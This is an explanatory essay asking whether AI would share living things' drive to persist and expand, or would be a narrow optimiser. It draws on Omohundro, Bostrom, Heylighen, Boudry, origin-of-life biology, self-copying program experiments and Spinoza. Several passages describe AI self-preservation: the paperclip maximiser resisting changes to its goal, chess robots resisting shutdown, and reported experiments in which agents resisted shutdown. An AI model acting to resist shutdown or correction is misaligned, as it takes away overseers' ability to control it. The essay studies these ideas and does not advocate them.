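# Would artificial intelligence share life's drive to persist and expand, or be a narrow optimiser?

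## Three questions about drives, optimisers and open-ended processes

Living things feed, repair damage, avoid danger and reproduce without anyone setting them the task. But people build artificial intelligence (AI) and decide what it is for. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a highly intelligent machine would nevertheless share life's tendency to persist and expand, or would pursue some fixed goal with no stake in its own existence. The answer affects what such machines would do to people, and to evolution, culture and science, which are all still producing new things.

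A bacterium, a chess program and an imaginary machine illustrate the possibilities. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it keeps changing direction until it is heading towards the food and away from the poison. Biologists call this chemotaxis. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats it as the simplest form of value system, in which "good" is whatever helps the cell survive and "bad" is whatever threatens it.

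Chess engines can beat any human player, but the philosopher Maarten Boudry noted in an essay for Human Progress, a website about long-run trends in human welfare, that none resists a reboot just as it is about to deliver mate. A blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), explains why. Programmers define a search space, the set of moves and positions that the program can consider, and "winning" has meaning only within that space. Pulling a plug is not a move in chess, so more computing power would never lead the program to do it. The post acknowledges that this argument no longer holds if designers widen the space. For example, a military drone that can identify and kill combatants might kill its opponent if it were taught chess.

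The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that even a chess robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take great care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reasoned that a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play any once it is off. This makes sense for the wider kind of machine, which can represent its own shutdown and act to prevent it. Boudry's engine can't do this, however well it plays, so Omohundro's remark is compatible with Boudry's.

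The imaginary machine is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives an exact definition of the goal: the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the machine takes the one it expects to produce the larger total. Its own survival does not count towards that total, so it would defend itself if it expected its continued operation to increase the total, and melt itself down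 for wire if it expected the reverse.

In Bostrom's version of the story, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system. According to Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the designers ask for one goal but the AI's internal processes settle on another, which looks completely arbitrary to a human. Both versions are illustrations rather than forecasts. They show that great intelligence could, in principle, serve a goal that no living thing would have.

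### Drives and goals

A drive to persist and expand is a system's tendency, across situations and regardless of its particular task, to act so that it, or more of its kind, goes on existing. The drive need not involve thought, since a bacterium has it without any idea of survival. Heylighen defines the drive of organisms more narrowly, as an inherent urge to maintain, repair, strengthen and reproduce a self-producing organisation, meaning one that continually makes its own parts. The broader definition also allows for a machine that has the drive without being alive in that sense, though whether such a machine is possible is disputed.

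A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only because it helps with something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies this distinction to survival. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. Designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it, but under a fairly wide range of conditions the agent would still have a reason to keep operating, because it could then continue to pursue whatever it does value. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The difference also affects behaviour, because an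 instrumental goal lapses once it stops serving the final one.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, blames much of the confusion on the word "goal". He argues that in evolved creatures it refers to bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self, while in digital systems it refers to narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. The contrast is useful but does not cover every case. The paperclip maximiser would have a narrow target and no concern for itself, but it would pursue that target in every context.

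That combination makes it a brute optimiser, a system that pushes one fixed measure as high as it can and gives no weight to anything else, including itself. A chess program is also a brute optimiser, but it is harmless because both what it maximises and the actions it can take are confined to the board.

### Open-ended processes

Biological evolution, culture and science are never complete. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining a system as open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

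In their example, a research laboratory publishes a series of papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. The student has read the papers up to time t and tries to predict a later paper T. The size of the student's error is ℓ(t, T), and E is its expected value.

- The series is novel if, for any t and any later paper T, there is a still later paper T′ that the student would predict worse: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder.
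- The series is learnable if reading more of it always helps. For any t′ between t and T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random noise illustrates why both conditions are needed. A viewer can learn the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing new appears, so the novelty condition fails. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the novelty condition is met but the learnability condition fails, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

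By this definition, whether a process is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept this and allow any observer, though they give humans priority on usefulness and safety. A process can therefore remain open-ended for a machine with a vast memory after people can no longer follow it. A process can also be open-ended for only a limited time. For example, the novelty of AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month of training.

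Optimising a fixed objective can produce open-ended results within a domain. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, come close to treating the two as opposites when they contrast open-ended AI, which explores without an explicit goal, with traditional systems that optimise a fixed objective. But one of the main examples of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its training rewarded only winning, and it kept finding ways of playing that experts did not expect and could learn from. It is harder to say what would happen to other processes if the domain were the whole world.

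### Keeping the questions apart

People often conflate three questions in this debate. Where does the drive of living things to persist and expand come from? Would a constructed intelligence start with this drive, acquire it later, or never have it? What would an AI, with or without the drive, do to other processes that are still developing?

Heylighen's paper answers all three questions in a single argument. It argues that the drive comes from self-production and natural selection, that present AI systems lack it because they neither produce themselves nor owe their design to a struggle for survival, and that there is therefore no reason to fear that they will want to dominate or exterminate humanity. Each step needs its own support. Heylighen could be right about the origin of the drive in organisms, and machines could still acquire it in some other way. Even if AI has no wish to dominate,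 that does not make it safe, because a system can do great damage without such a wish.

Boudry, who shares most of Heylighen's conclusions, concedes this last point. In the discussion under his Human Progress essay, he agreed that an AI without stable dispositions or any "caring" could still cause a lot of havoc, though he doubts it could take over the world against determined human resistance. In *What Does AI Want?* he compares AI to viruses, which may not want to kill anyone but still do. The paperclip maximiser is the extreme case, because it would be destructive on the largest scale while valuing itself only as a means to its goal.

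The reverse combination is common in nature. Elephants have as strong a survival drive as any animal, but female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, as Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* reports. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance. If the same drive is compatible with both ways of life, knowing that an AI had it would not be enough to predict how the AI would treat those around it. That would also depend heavily on what else the AI valued and what it had to compete for.

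### Survival against goal

Self-protection alone is poor evidence of a drive to persist. A delivery robot that steers around a hole both avoids damage and delivers the parcel, so an observer cannot tell which purpose the steering served. It is more informative to ask which a system gives up when its own continuation conflicts with its assigned goal.

In the same discussion, Boudry gave the example of an intelligent drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. A reader replied that the drone preserves itself until the last moment, since it must not explode on the way. That is true, but we would expect the same if survival were only a means to reaching the target. Once there, the drone destroys itself, whereas one with its own drive to survive would have some tendency to turn back.

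The reader's better objection was that living things also sacrifice themselves. Octopuses starve while they guard their eggs, and ants drown so that other ants can cross water on their bodies. These animals still have the drive, but they keep their kind going rather than themselves, which is why the definition above includes "more of its kind". The same distinction applies to software. An AI gives up very little if it lets one copy stop while a thousand others run. Bostrom notes that a program can move to other hardware or make exact duplicates, so it may have little reason to protect one particular copy, and the continuity of its goals may matter more.

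An AI might also abandon its assignment and stay in operation because training has left it with a goal that nobody intended, as in Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story. From outside, this would look just like a drive to survive. We could tell the two apart only by looking at further cases, in which the unintended goal also conflicted with survival. The chess program, by contrast, weighs neither its game nor its survival, and loses both when the power is cut.

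The test can now be applied to real systems, most of them built on language models. Developers first train such a model to predict missing or following words in billions of human-written texts, then reinforce answers that people rate highly or that solve a set task. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools such as files, email and a programming environment, give it a multi-step task, and feed back the result of each action so that it can choose the next. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reviews experiments in which such agents resisted shutdown, and interprets the resistance as a by-product of the task rather than a survival instinct. In many such experiments, though, staying on also helped the agent finish its work, so survival and the goal still favoured the same behaviour.

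### Four positions

One view is that everything that lasts, or intelligence itself, has the drive to persist and expand. *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that self-perpetuation is the only thing in the living world that deserves to be called a goal, because an organism that neglects it disappears. Heylighen and Boudry hold that a constructed intelligence has no drive of its own and takes its goals from the people who build and use it. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that any sufficiently capable goal-seeker will tend to protect itself as a means to its final goal, whatever that goal is. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks believes that competition between developers is already exposing AI to natural selection, which would in time favour systems that look after their own survival and spread. Boudry describes and opposes this argument in *Why HAL 9000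 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*.

These positions imply different results for the test. If survival is only a means, an AI will give up its existence once that no longer serves its goal, as the paperclip maximiser would. If Heylighen is right, it will give up its existence without ever having tried to preserve itself. An AI that abandoned its assignment merely to keep running, with no further goal to serve, would be evidence that the drive comes with persistence or intelligence as such, or that selection had produced it.

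## Where the drive of living things comes from

Biologists give two explanations for why a bacterium turns towards food and a stone does not. The first is that the cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it will stop existing. The second is that the cell's ancestors left descendants while many of their neighbours left none. The explanations are compatible, but they set different conditions for having a drive, and some things meet the conditions of only one.

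### Self-production

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, to describe what makes a living thing alive. Their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network through their interactions and mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on working.

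A car also consists of linked processes, but factories make its parts, and running the engine produces motion rather than more car. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A crystal keeps its organisation by staying still. A cell keeps its organisation while the matter in it changes, and this only works as long as the processes continue. A car with its engine off is still a car, whereas a cell whose chemistry stops will usually fall apart. (Dried bacterial spores and frozen embryos are exceptions, because their structure can survive a pause.)

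Philosophers call this kind of existence precarious. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate them with a glider from the Game of Life. The game is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that re-forms one square further along every few steps. They argue that each type of fragility depends on which features of a system are there from the start and which emerge and need constant upkeep. In the ordinary game, the grid and the rule cannot fail, but a collision can destroy the glider. A cell has to maintain far more of what it depends on than a glider does.

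Precariousness alone does not produce a drive. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame is an example of the simple kind, because it sustains its own combustion but can't do anything different when conditions get worse. A bacterium can change course when conditions get worse. This is recursive self-maintenance, and it gives the bacterium a tendency, which the flame lacks, to act for its own continuation across different situations.

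*A Matter of Time* (2026) describes an organism's tendency to keep itself viable as the most basic form of goal-directedness. This goal comes from the organism's own organisation, whereas a machine's goal is usually set in advance by someone outside it. The paper does not count this tendency as full agency, which would also require the organism to adjust its behaviour to things that have not happened yet.

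Maturana and Varela would object even to the word "goal". They wrote that living systems are "purposeless systems". They argued that a system's organisation consists only of relations between its parts and rules for how those parts change, and that each state follows from the one before. On their account, an observer introduces purpose by using a later state to explain an earlier one.

In the same book, Maturana gives the example of two teams of thirteen workers, each team building a house. One team has a leader and a full set of plans. The members of the other team have identical instruction books, which don't mention houses or windows and only tell a worker what to do in a given position relative to the others. Both teams end up with a house, but nobody in the team without plans needs to know what they are building. Maturana thinks that genes and nervous systems work like those instructions.

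Later philosophers in the enactivist tradition take the opposite view. They argue that a self-producing organism has a perspective from which some things are good for it and others bad, so that sugar matters to a bacterium in a way that wax does not matter to a flame. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, reply that this does not follow from the circular organisation of living things. Maturana accepts the same facts about how organisms interact with their environments without attributing purposes to them, so enactivists need a further premise. One candidate is that we know from our own lives what it is like to have purposes, and that other organisms are alive as we are. Villalobos and Ward leave open whether such an argument could succeed.

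This dispute has much less bearing on the drive to persist and expand than it might seem. The drive is a matter of behaviour, and the bacterium behaves differently from the flame whether or not anything matters to it. A more serious gap is that self-production doesn't explain expansion. A cell that repaired itself for ever and never divided would still fit Maturana and Varela's definition.

### Natural selection

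Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. A population evolves by natural selection while all three hold:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differences in reproduction.** Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment.
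- **Inheritance.** Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

These conditions don't specify how inheritance works, so it could happen through culture as well as through genes. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other.

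Natural selection can also act on things that are not alive. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and the variants that were copied faster took over. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the original would multiply about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant about 1.5 millionfold. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

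Much smaller differences have the same effect if they last. Suppose that a variant starts at odds of 1 to 999, meaning that one individual in a thousand carries it, and that its carriers leave 1% more offspring per generation than the others. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so after *t* generations they are

odds(*t*) = (1/999) × 1.01^*t*.

For the odds to reach 999 to 1, 1.01^*t* must equal 999 × 999, or 998,001. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln(998,001) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations. The variant spreads slowly at first, taking about 230 generations to reach 1% of the population and about 690 to reach half. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would take less than three weeks to complete the process, while humans, at 25 years per generation, would take almost 35,000 years. The calculation assumes a large population in which many individuals already carry the variant.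 A single new mutant with such a small advantage would most likely disappear by chance.

The same arithmetic shows why selection produces expansion as well as persistence. Suppose the 999 are indestructible but never reproduce, while the one individual of the rare type lives for a single generation and leaves, on average, 1.01 offspring like itself. Ignoring chance again, the short-lived type grows by 1% per generation, so the odds follow the same formula. After about 1,390 generations, there are roughly a million of the short-lived type, and the 999 indestructible individuals make up about a thousandth of the population.

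This result depends on room to grow. If the environment had exactly 1,000 places, the indestructible individuals would keep 999 of them for ever. But real organisms die, so places become vacant, and the variants that fill them fastest become more common. Survival still helps, since an animal that dies before breeding leaves no offspring, but selection favours survival only as far as it leads to more copies.

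Self-production and selection may have worked together from the beginning. Lewontin summarises the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin's theory about coacervates, droplets that formed in water before there were cells. The droplets took in small molecules and grew, but they also tended to break down. Those whose composition made them more stable or faster-growing lasted, divided and replaced the others. On this account, individuals differ in how well they keep themselves going, and selection accumulates whatever improves this ability.

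Heylighen combines the two accounts in a similar way. Organisms, like rivers, hurricanes and flames, exist only while energy and matter flow through them. In the non-living cases, something external, such as gravity or a supply of fuel, drives the flow. In living things, evolution has turned this external force into an internal one, so they go looking for what they need, as a thirsty animal does when it travels a long way to find water.

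### Stand-ins for fitness

Selection on its own is a wasteful way to guide behaviour, because it works by eliminating organisms that get things wrong. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that organisms have evolved internal substitutes for it, which he called vicarious selectors. Bitter taste is one example. Many bitter things are poisonous, and animals that swallowed them tended to die, so animals evolved to spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill them.

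Heylighen describes how such selectors build on one another. The simplest is the cell membrane, which lets useful molecules in and keeps harmful ones out. Pain, a sign of possible injury, makes an animal pull back from what is hurting it. An animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine stepping into it can avoid the pain as well. Campbell called the result a nested hierarchy of selectors, in which those that evolved later are usually more abstract and let the organism anticipate further ahead. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about the theory of evolving systems, this idea explains how blind trial and error could develop into intelligent search guided by earlier knowledge.

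*The Organization of Knowledge (2022)* criticises Campbell's theory for leaving out how the substitute works. The fact that selection retained a taste does not explain what makes that taste a guide to poison. The paper argues that the explanation is how the inner state regulates the organism's behaviour and internal condition. A bitter taste that had no effect on swallowing would not protect anyone. This criticism supports combining the two accounts, since selection explains why the organism has the mechanism and the organism's organisation explains how it works.

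If Campbell is right, organisms do not pursue fitness itself. No animal calculates which action can be expected to give it the most descendants, the way the paperclip maximiser calculates which will produce the most paperclips. Heylighen stresses that the selectors never add up to a single score. Hunger, thirst, fear and sexual desire each respond to a different part of the situation, and they often conflict. In the conditions under which they evolved, together they amount to a drive to persist and expand, so an organism doesn't need a separate desire for survival.

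The substitutes can also fail. A sweet fruit can be poisonous, and an animal that likes sweetness will eat it anyway. Selection removes tendencies that systematically go wrong, but this takes many generations. When the environment changes faster than that, organisms keep following signals that no longer lead to survival or reproduction.

### Exceptions to self-preservation

The claim that self-perpetuation is the only goal in the living world has many counterexamples if it means that every living thing tries to keep itself alive.

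Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, use up their bodies on the journey and on spawning, and die soon afterwards. Selection can favour this. Suppose one female puts all her energy into spawning, lays 4,000 eggs and dies, while another lays 3,000 and keeps enough strength to have a one-in-ten chance of returning to lay 3,000 more. The second female would lay 3,300 eggs on average, so the first would leave more offspring. Atlantic salmon sometimes survive to spawn again. Selection is more likely to favour surviving the first breeding season when an animal that saves some strength has a good chance of breeding again.

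Worker honeybees rarely reproduce, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies because her barbed sting tears loose. The biologist William Hamilton explained such behaviour in 1964 with the rule that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*. Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings in most animals, *r* is one half, so the help must produce more than two extra offspring for each one the helper gives up. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included colonies with sterile workers in their list of major evolutionary transitions, which Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* reproduces. After such a transition, entities that could once reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

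The cells of an animal's body are in the same position as the bees. As a human hand develops in the womb, cells between the fingers destroy themselves in an orderly process. Damaged cells often do the same. A cell line that escapes these controls and multiplies as fast as it can is a cancer. Lewontin describes tumour growth as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal tissue. These cells die with the body, except in the few cancers that can spread from one animal to another.

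The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators from interactors. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene. An interactor is something that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, such as an organism, so that some replicators get copied more than others. The salmon's body is an interactor. It seeks food and avoids predators for most of its life, then wears out, but its genes continue in its offspring. Selection preserves the sequence of those genes, so no particular molecule of DNA has to last.

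Whether a gene, a body or a lineage lasts depends on the relative strength of selection at each level, so bodies and populations are not always just a means of preserving genes. Lewontin discusses gene variants in house mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. Selection within the male therefore favours the variant, while selection among mice opposes it. In a small population, a variant that causes sterility can spread to every individual, and then the population dies out and the variant is lost with it.

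Human contraception needs a different explanation, because many people who use it knowingly leave fewer descendants than they could, whereas salmon, bees and dying cells typically help to spread copies of their genes. Campbell's theory easily explains this. Sexual desire and affection led to children reliably enough in the past that a separate wish for as many descendants as possible was unnecessary. Contraception now lets people satisfy these desires without having children. If people pursued fitness itself, men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

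Natural selection still favours inherited traits that lead people to have more children despite contraception, so these traits should become more common. But a trait with a 1% advantage would take more than 17,000 years to spread from one person in a thousand to half the population, and customs change much faster than that. People who decide against having children still avoid danger, which shows that the drive to persist can exist without the drive to expand.

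All living things descend from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced. This explains why drives towards survival and reproduction are so widespread, but living things do not share a universal drive to survive. We also cannot predict from this ancestry what a particular organism will do when its life conflicts with something else.

### Self-copying programs

Viruses show that reproduction doesn't require self-production. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) contrasts them with bacteria, which process energy and maintain themselves. A virus is inert outside a cell and relies on the cell's machinery to reproduce, yet it evolves. But viruses exist only because there are cells to infect, so they don't show whether copying could begin without any living thing. Researchers at Google and the University of Chicago tested this with computer programs.

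In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. They used an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move a pointer, change a byte, copy a byte or repeat a loop. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte string, ran it, then split it and returned the halves to the soup. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a program could overwrite both itself and its partner.

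Nobody scored the programs or rewarded them for copying. Earlier systems such as Tierra also set no tasks, but their designers seeded them with a handwritten self-copying program. Here all the programs were random at the start. To detect when a self-copying program had taken over, the researchers compressed the contents of the soup, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes.

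Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers usually changed bytes at random at a low rate, but takeovers were about as frequent without these mutations. To find out whether the copiers were there from the start, they stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only 3 takeovers. When they planted a working copier in the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. They concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting strings or mutations.

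Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognises a copier directly, before it has spread. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. It does this in several independent trials and checks how much of the program comes through intact. With this test they could compare the soup with pure chance:

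| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful non-instruction value made more common | 94,000 |

The soup found copiers about six times as efficiently as sampling uniform random strings did, but much less efficiently than sampling random strings with a better mix of bytes. Interaction is therefore not an especially powerful way to discover copiers, but they need it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto. The 2024 experiments measured takeovers, which require both discovery and spread, so their results cannot separate the two.

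The revision also weakens a larger claim. In a book chapter published by Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas states that transitions in the soup show the same features as the major transitions in evolution, in which smaller replicators combine into larger ones. Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, tested whether copiers had to develop by combining previously copied pieces. They cancelled any interaction that built up combinations beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared but no longer took over. They appeared somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits that allowed copying. The first copiers therefore didn't need to develop by combining copied pieces, though combining may matter later.

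Whether self-copying programs emerge also depends heavily on the programming language. In one version of a language called Forth, a simple copier needs only one byte, and copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no copier appeared in billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes, and even a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier produced none. Copiers planted in these soups did spread, so the obstacle was that the first copier did not emerge by itself.

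Once a soup contains copiers that sometimes change, it meets Lewontin's conditions, and selection begins to shape them. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier could not tolerate zeros. Zeros built up in the soup, and then a new family of copiers took over. In another experiment, many programs shared one long string, and the computer started executing it at random points. Starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The copiers that evolved often had a long stretch of useless code before the working part, probably because this made a bad start less likely, although it also left room for fewer copies.

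The experiments show that a tendency to make more of one's kind can arise without a designer who wants it or any measure of success. Even the simplest copier has part of a drive to persist and expand, in the broad sense, because it copies itself onto almost any neighbour. But it does very little to persist. Half the time a copier is on the right-hand side of its pair, where the other program runs first and may destroy it, and it cannot detect this or respond. It has nothing like taste or pain. It doesn't have to find energy or repair its parts, because the computer runs every string in the soup, whether or not the string does anything. The experiments support the selection account of expansion, but they do not show how anything comes to protect itself as a bacterium does.

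### Requirements for a drive

On the self-production account, a drive requires a system that makes its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped. The system must also be able to change its behaviour when its continuation is threatened, which rules out a candle flame. The system doesn't need ancestors. If chemists assembled an exact duplicate of a bacterium from simple molecules, it would swim towards sugar as the original does, and enactivists would say the sugar was good for it. A virus or a self-copying program would not qualify, however many copies of it there were.

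On the selection account, a drive requires a history in a population whose members vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates because of them. This doesn't require a particular material or a metabolism, so RNA in a test tube and strings of bytes can both begin to evolve. But selection can produce a tendency to multiply long before it produces anything that acts to save itself. Self-preservation also requires variants that respond to danger, and an environment in which responding leads to more copies. The newly assembled bacterium is a problem for this account, because it would behave as if it had the drive without having the history. A natural reply is that selection explains where such organisation comes from in practice, because chance would almost never assemble it.

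Heylighen requires both, and *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) similarly argues that an organism must maintain its self-producing organisation throughout its life, and must also pass it on to its offspring if it is to evolve. All known cells fit this description, but they share a common ancestry, so they don't prove that both conditions are necessary. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza required neither, and attributed a striving to persevere, which he called conatus, to each thing simply because it exists.

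## The view that the drive belongs to everything that lasts, or to intelligence itself

If Spinoza was right, a machine would have the drive to persist as soon as it existed. Metabolism and ancestry would explain the elaborate ways in which organisms pursue survival, but not why they pursue it at all. Later writers have reached similar conclusions from the logic of survival, physics and the nature of intelligence. These arguments make the best case that AI would share the drive, because they don't require AI to resemble a living thing.

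### Spinoza's argument

The Stoics had already based their ethics on an impulse to self-preservation, as *Striving*, a reference entry on Spinoza's term, points out. By the seventeenth century, the new mechanical science had made purposes in nature look suspect. Spinoza, in his *Ethics* (1677), therefore tried to prove the old idea in the manner of geometry. The core of the proof is in propositions 4 to 7 of the third part:

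4. Only an external cause can destroy a thing. A definition affirms what a thing is and denies none of it, so anyone who considers the thing alone will find nothing in it that could destroy it.
5. Two things are contrary if one can destroy the other, and contrary things cannot belong to the same object. Otherwise the object would contain something able to destroy it, which proposition 4 rules out.
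6. Each thing strives, as far as it depends on itself, to persist in its being. Every individual thing expresses the power of God, which for Spinoza is the power of nature itself. It contains nothing that could destroy it, and it is opposed to whatever could.
7. This striving is the essence of the thing. A thing has no power except what follows from its nature, so no separate force makes it strive.

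Proposition 4 is easiest to accept for something like a chalk circle. The circle disappears because someone wipes the board, and nothing in the definition of a circle would bring that about.

The step from proposition 5 to proposition 6 is harder. Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with the most serious objection. Proposition 5 shows at most that a thing is unlike whatever would destroy it, whereas proposition 6 requires that the thing exert itself against its destroyer. A sandcastle, for example, is incompatible with the tide but does nothing to hold it back. *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* adds that a thing which doesn't strive to destroy itself might strive for nothing, or for something other than persistence.

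Viljanen defends Spinoza using Kant's distinction between contradictory properties and opposed forces. One object cannot be both square and round, but opposed forces can act on it, as when a body pulled equally left and right stays at rest. Striving involves forces, while proposition 5 seems to concern contradictions. Viljanen thinks the remark about God's power fills this gap, because it makes each thing a centre of activity that constantly produces the effects that follow from its nature. Such a thing would push back against anything that interfered. Lin (2004), in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*, finds two arguments in the proof. He rejects the one from the impossibility of self-destruction and accepts the one from God's power.

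Both defences make the argument depend on Spinoza's wider metaphysics. Someone who already believes that every finite thing is a share of nature's power, always at work, needs little more to accept proposition 6, but the defences give anyone else no reason to think that a computer strives.

Spinoza's argument also moves from persisting to growing. In an earlier book he wrote that each thing strives to remain in its present state, but in the *Ethics* he replaced "state" with "being". Viljanen takes a thing's being to include the effects that follow from its essence, so that persevering means exercising its powers and not merely staying the same. Spinoza describes joy as a passage to greater power, and holds that people strive for whatever they imagine will bring them joy.

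But a thing can exercise all the power it has without seeking more. An axiom in the fourth part of the *Ethics* suggests a reason to seek more, which is that for every individual thing, there is something stronger that can destroy it. A finite thing that strives to last would therefore do well to become stronger. On this reasoning, expansion is a means to persistence, and a thing that faced no threat would not need to expand.

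### Rocks and self-destruction

Proposition 6 covers everything, including rocks. In their introduction to a 2021 special issue of the journal *Conatus*, Özel and Psarros observe that philosophers who extended striving to lifeless matter arrived at the idea of inertia, a body's tendency to keep passively to its state of motion. A rock has inertia, and its chemical bonds resist a hammer, but unlike the bacterium that turns away from poison, it does not react as the hammer approaches.

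The claim that everything that lasts strives to persist can be understood in two ways. If striving is only inertia and cohesion, every computer strives, but we can't infer from this whether a computer would try to prevent someone from switching it off. If striving means acting to avoid destruction, rocks last without striving, so existence alone doesn't produce a drive.

Proposition 4 also faces apparent counterexamples. As a hand develops, some of its cells die through a process that their own genes make possible. An atom of carbon-14 decays without any known external trigger, and half of any sample decays in about 5,700 years.

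Spinoza would reply that a thing which seems to destroy itself is at least two things, one of which destroys the other. "External" means external to a thing's essence, so a cause can be external even if it lies inside the body. He explained suicide in the same way, saying that Seneca opened his veins because a tyrant forced him to choose the lesser evil, and that other people kill themselves because hidden external causes have changed their nature. Dağ notes in *Suicide of Rationality, Rationality of Suicide* that Spinoza's readers have debated this explanation considerably.

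The reply protects proposition 4 by counting whatever destroys a thing as foreign to it. No observation could then prove the proposition wrong, and it could not predict what anything will do. Suppose a program deletes its own files when it finishes a job. If its essence is to carry out its code, the deletion follows from its essence and proposition 4 is false. If the instruction to delete them is not part of its essence, proposition 4 survives, but the program still deletes itself.

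### The will to live and the will to power

Arthur Schopenhauer agreed with Spinoza that striving is present throughout nature. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he recalled Spinoza's remark that a thrown stone, if it were conscious, would believe it was flying by its own will, and added that the stone would be right. Spinoza described many things, each striving to preserve its own being, but Schopenhauer saw a single blind will with no final aim. In living things it appears as the will to live, which makes them feed, fight and breed without lasting satisfaction.

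Schopenhauer also believed that people who understood this could stop willing, as he thought some ascetics had. Spinoza's view rules that out, because he held that a thing's striving is its essence. If Schopenhauer was right, an intelligent being could have a drive that runs through all of nature and still turn against it.

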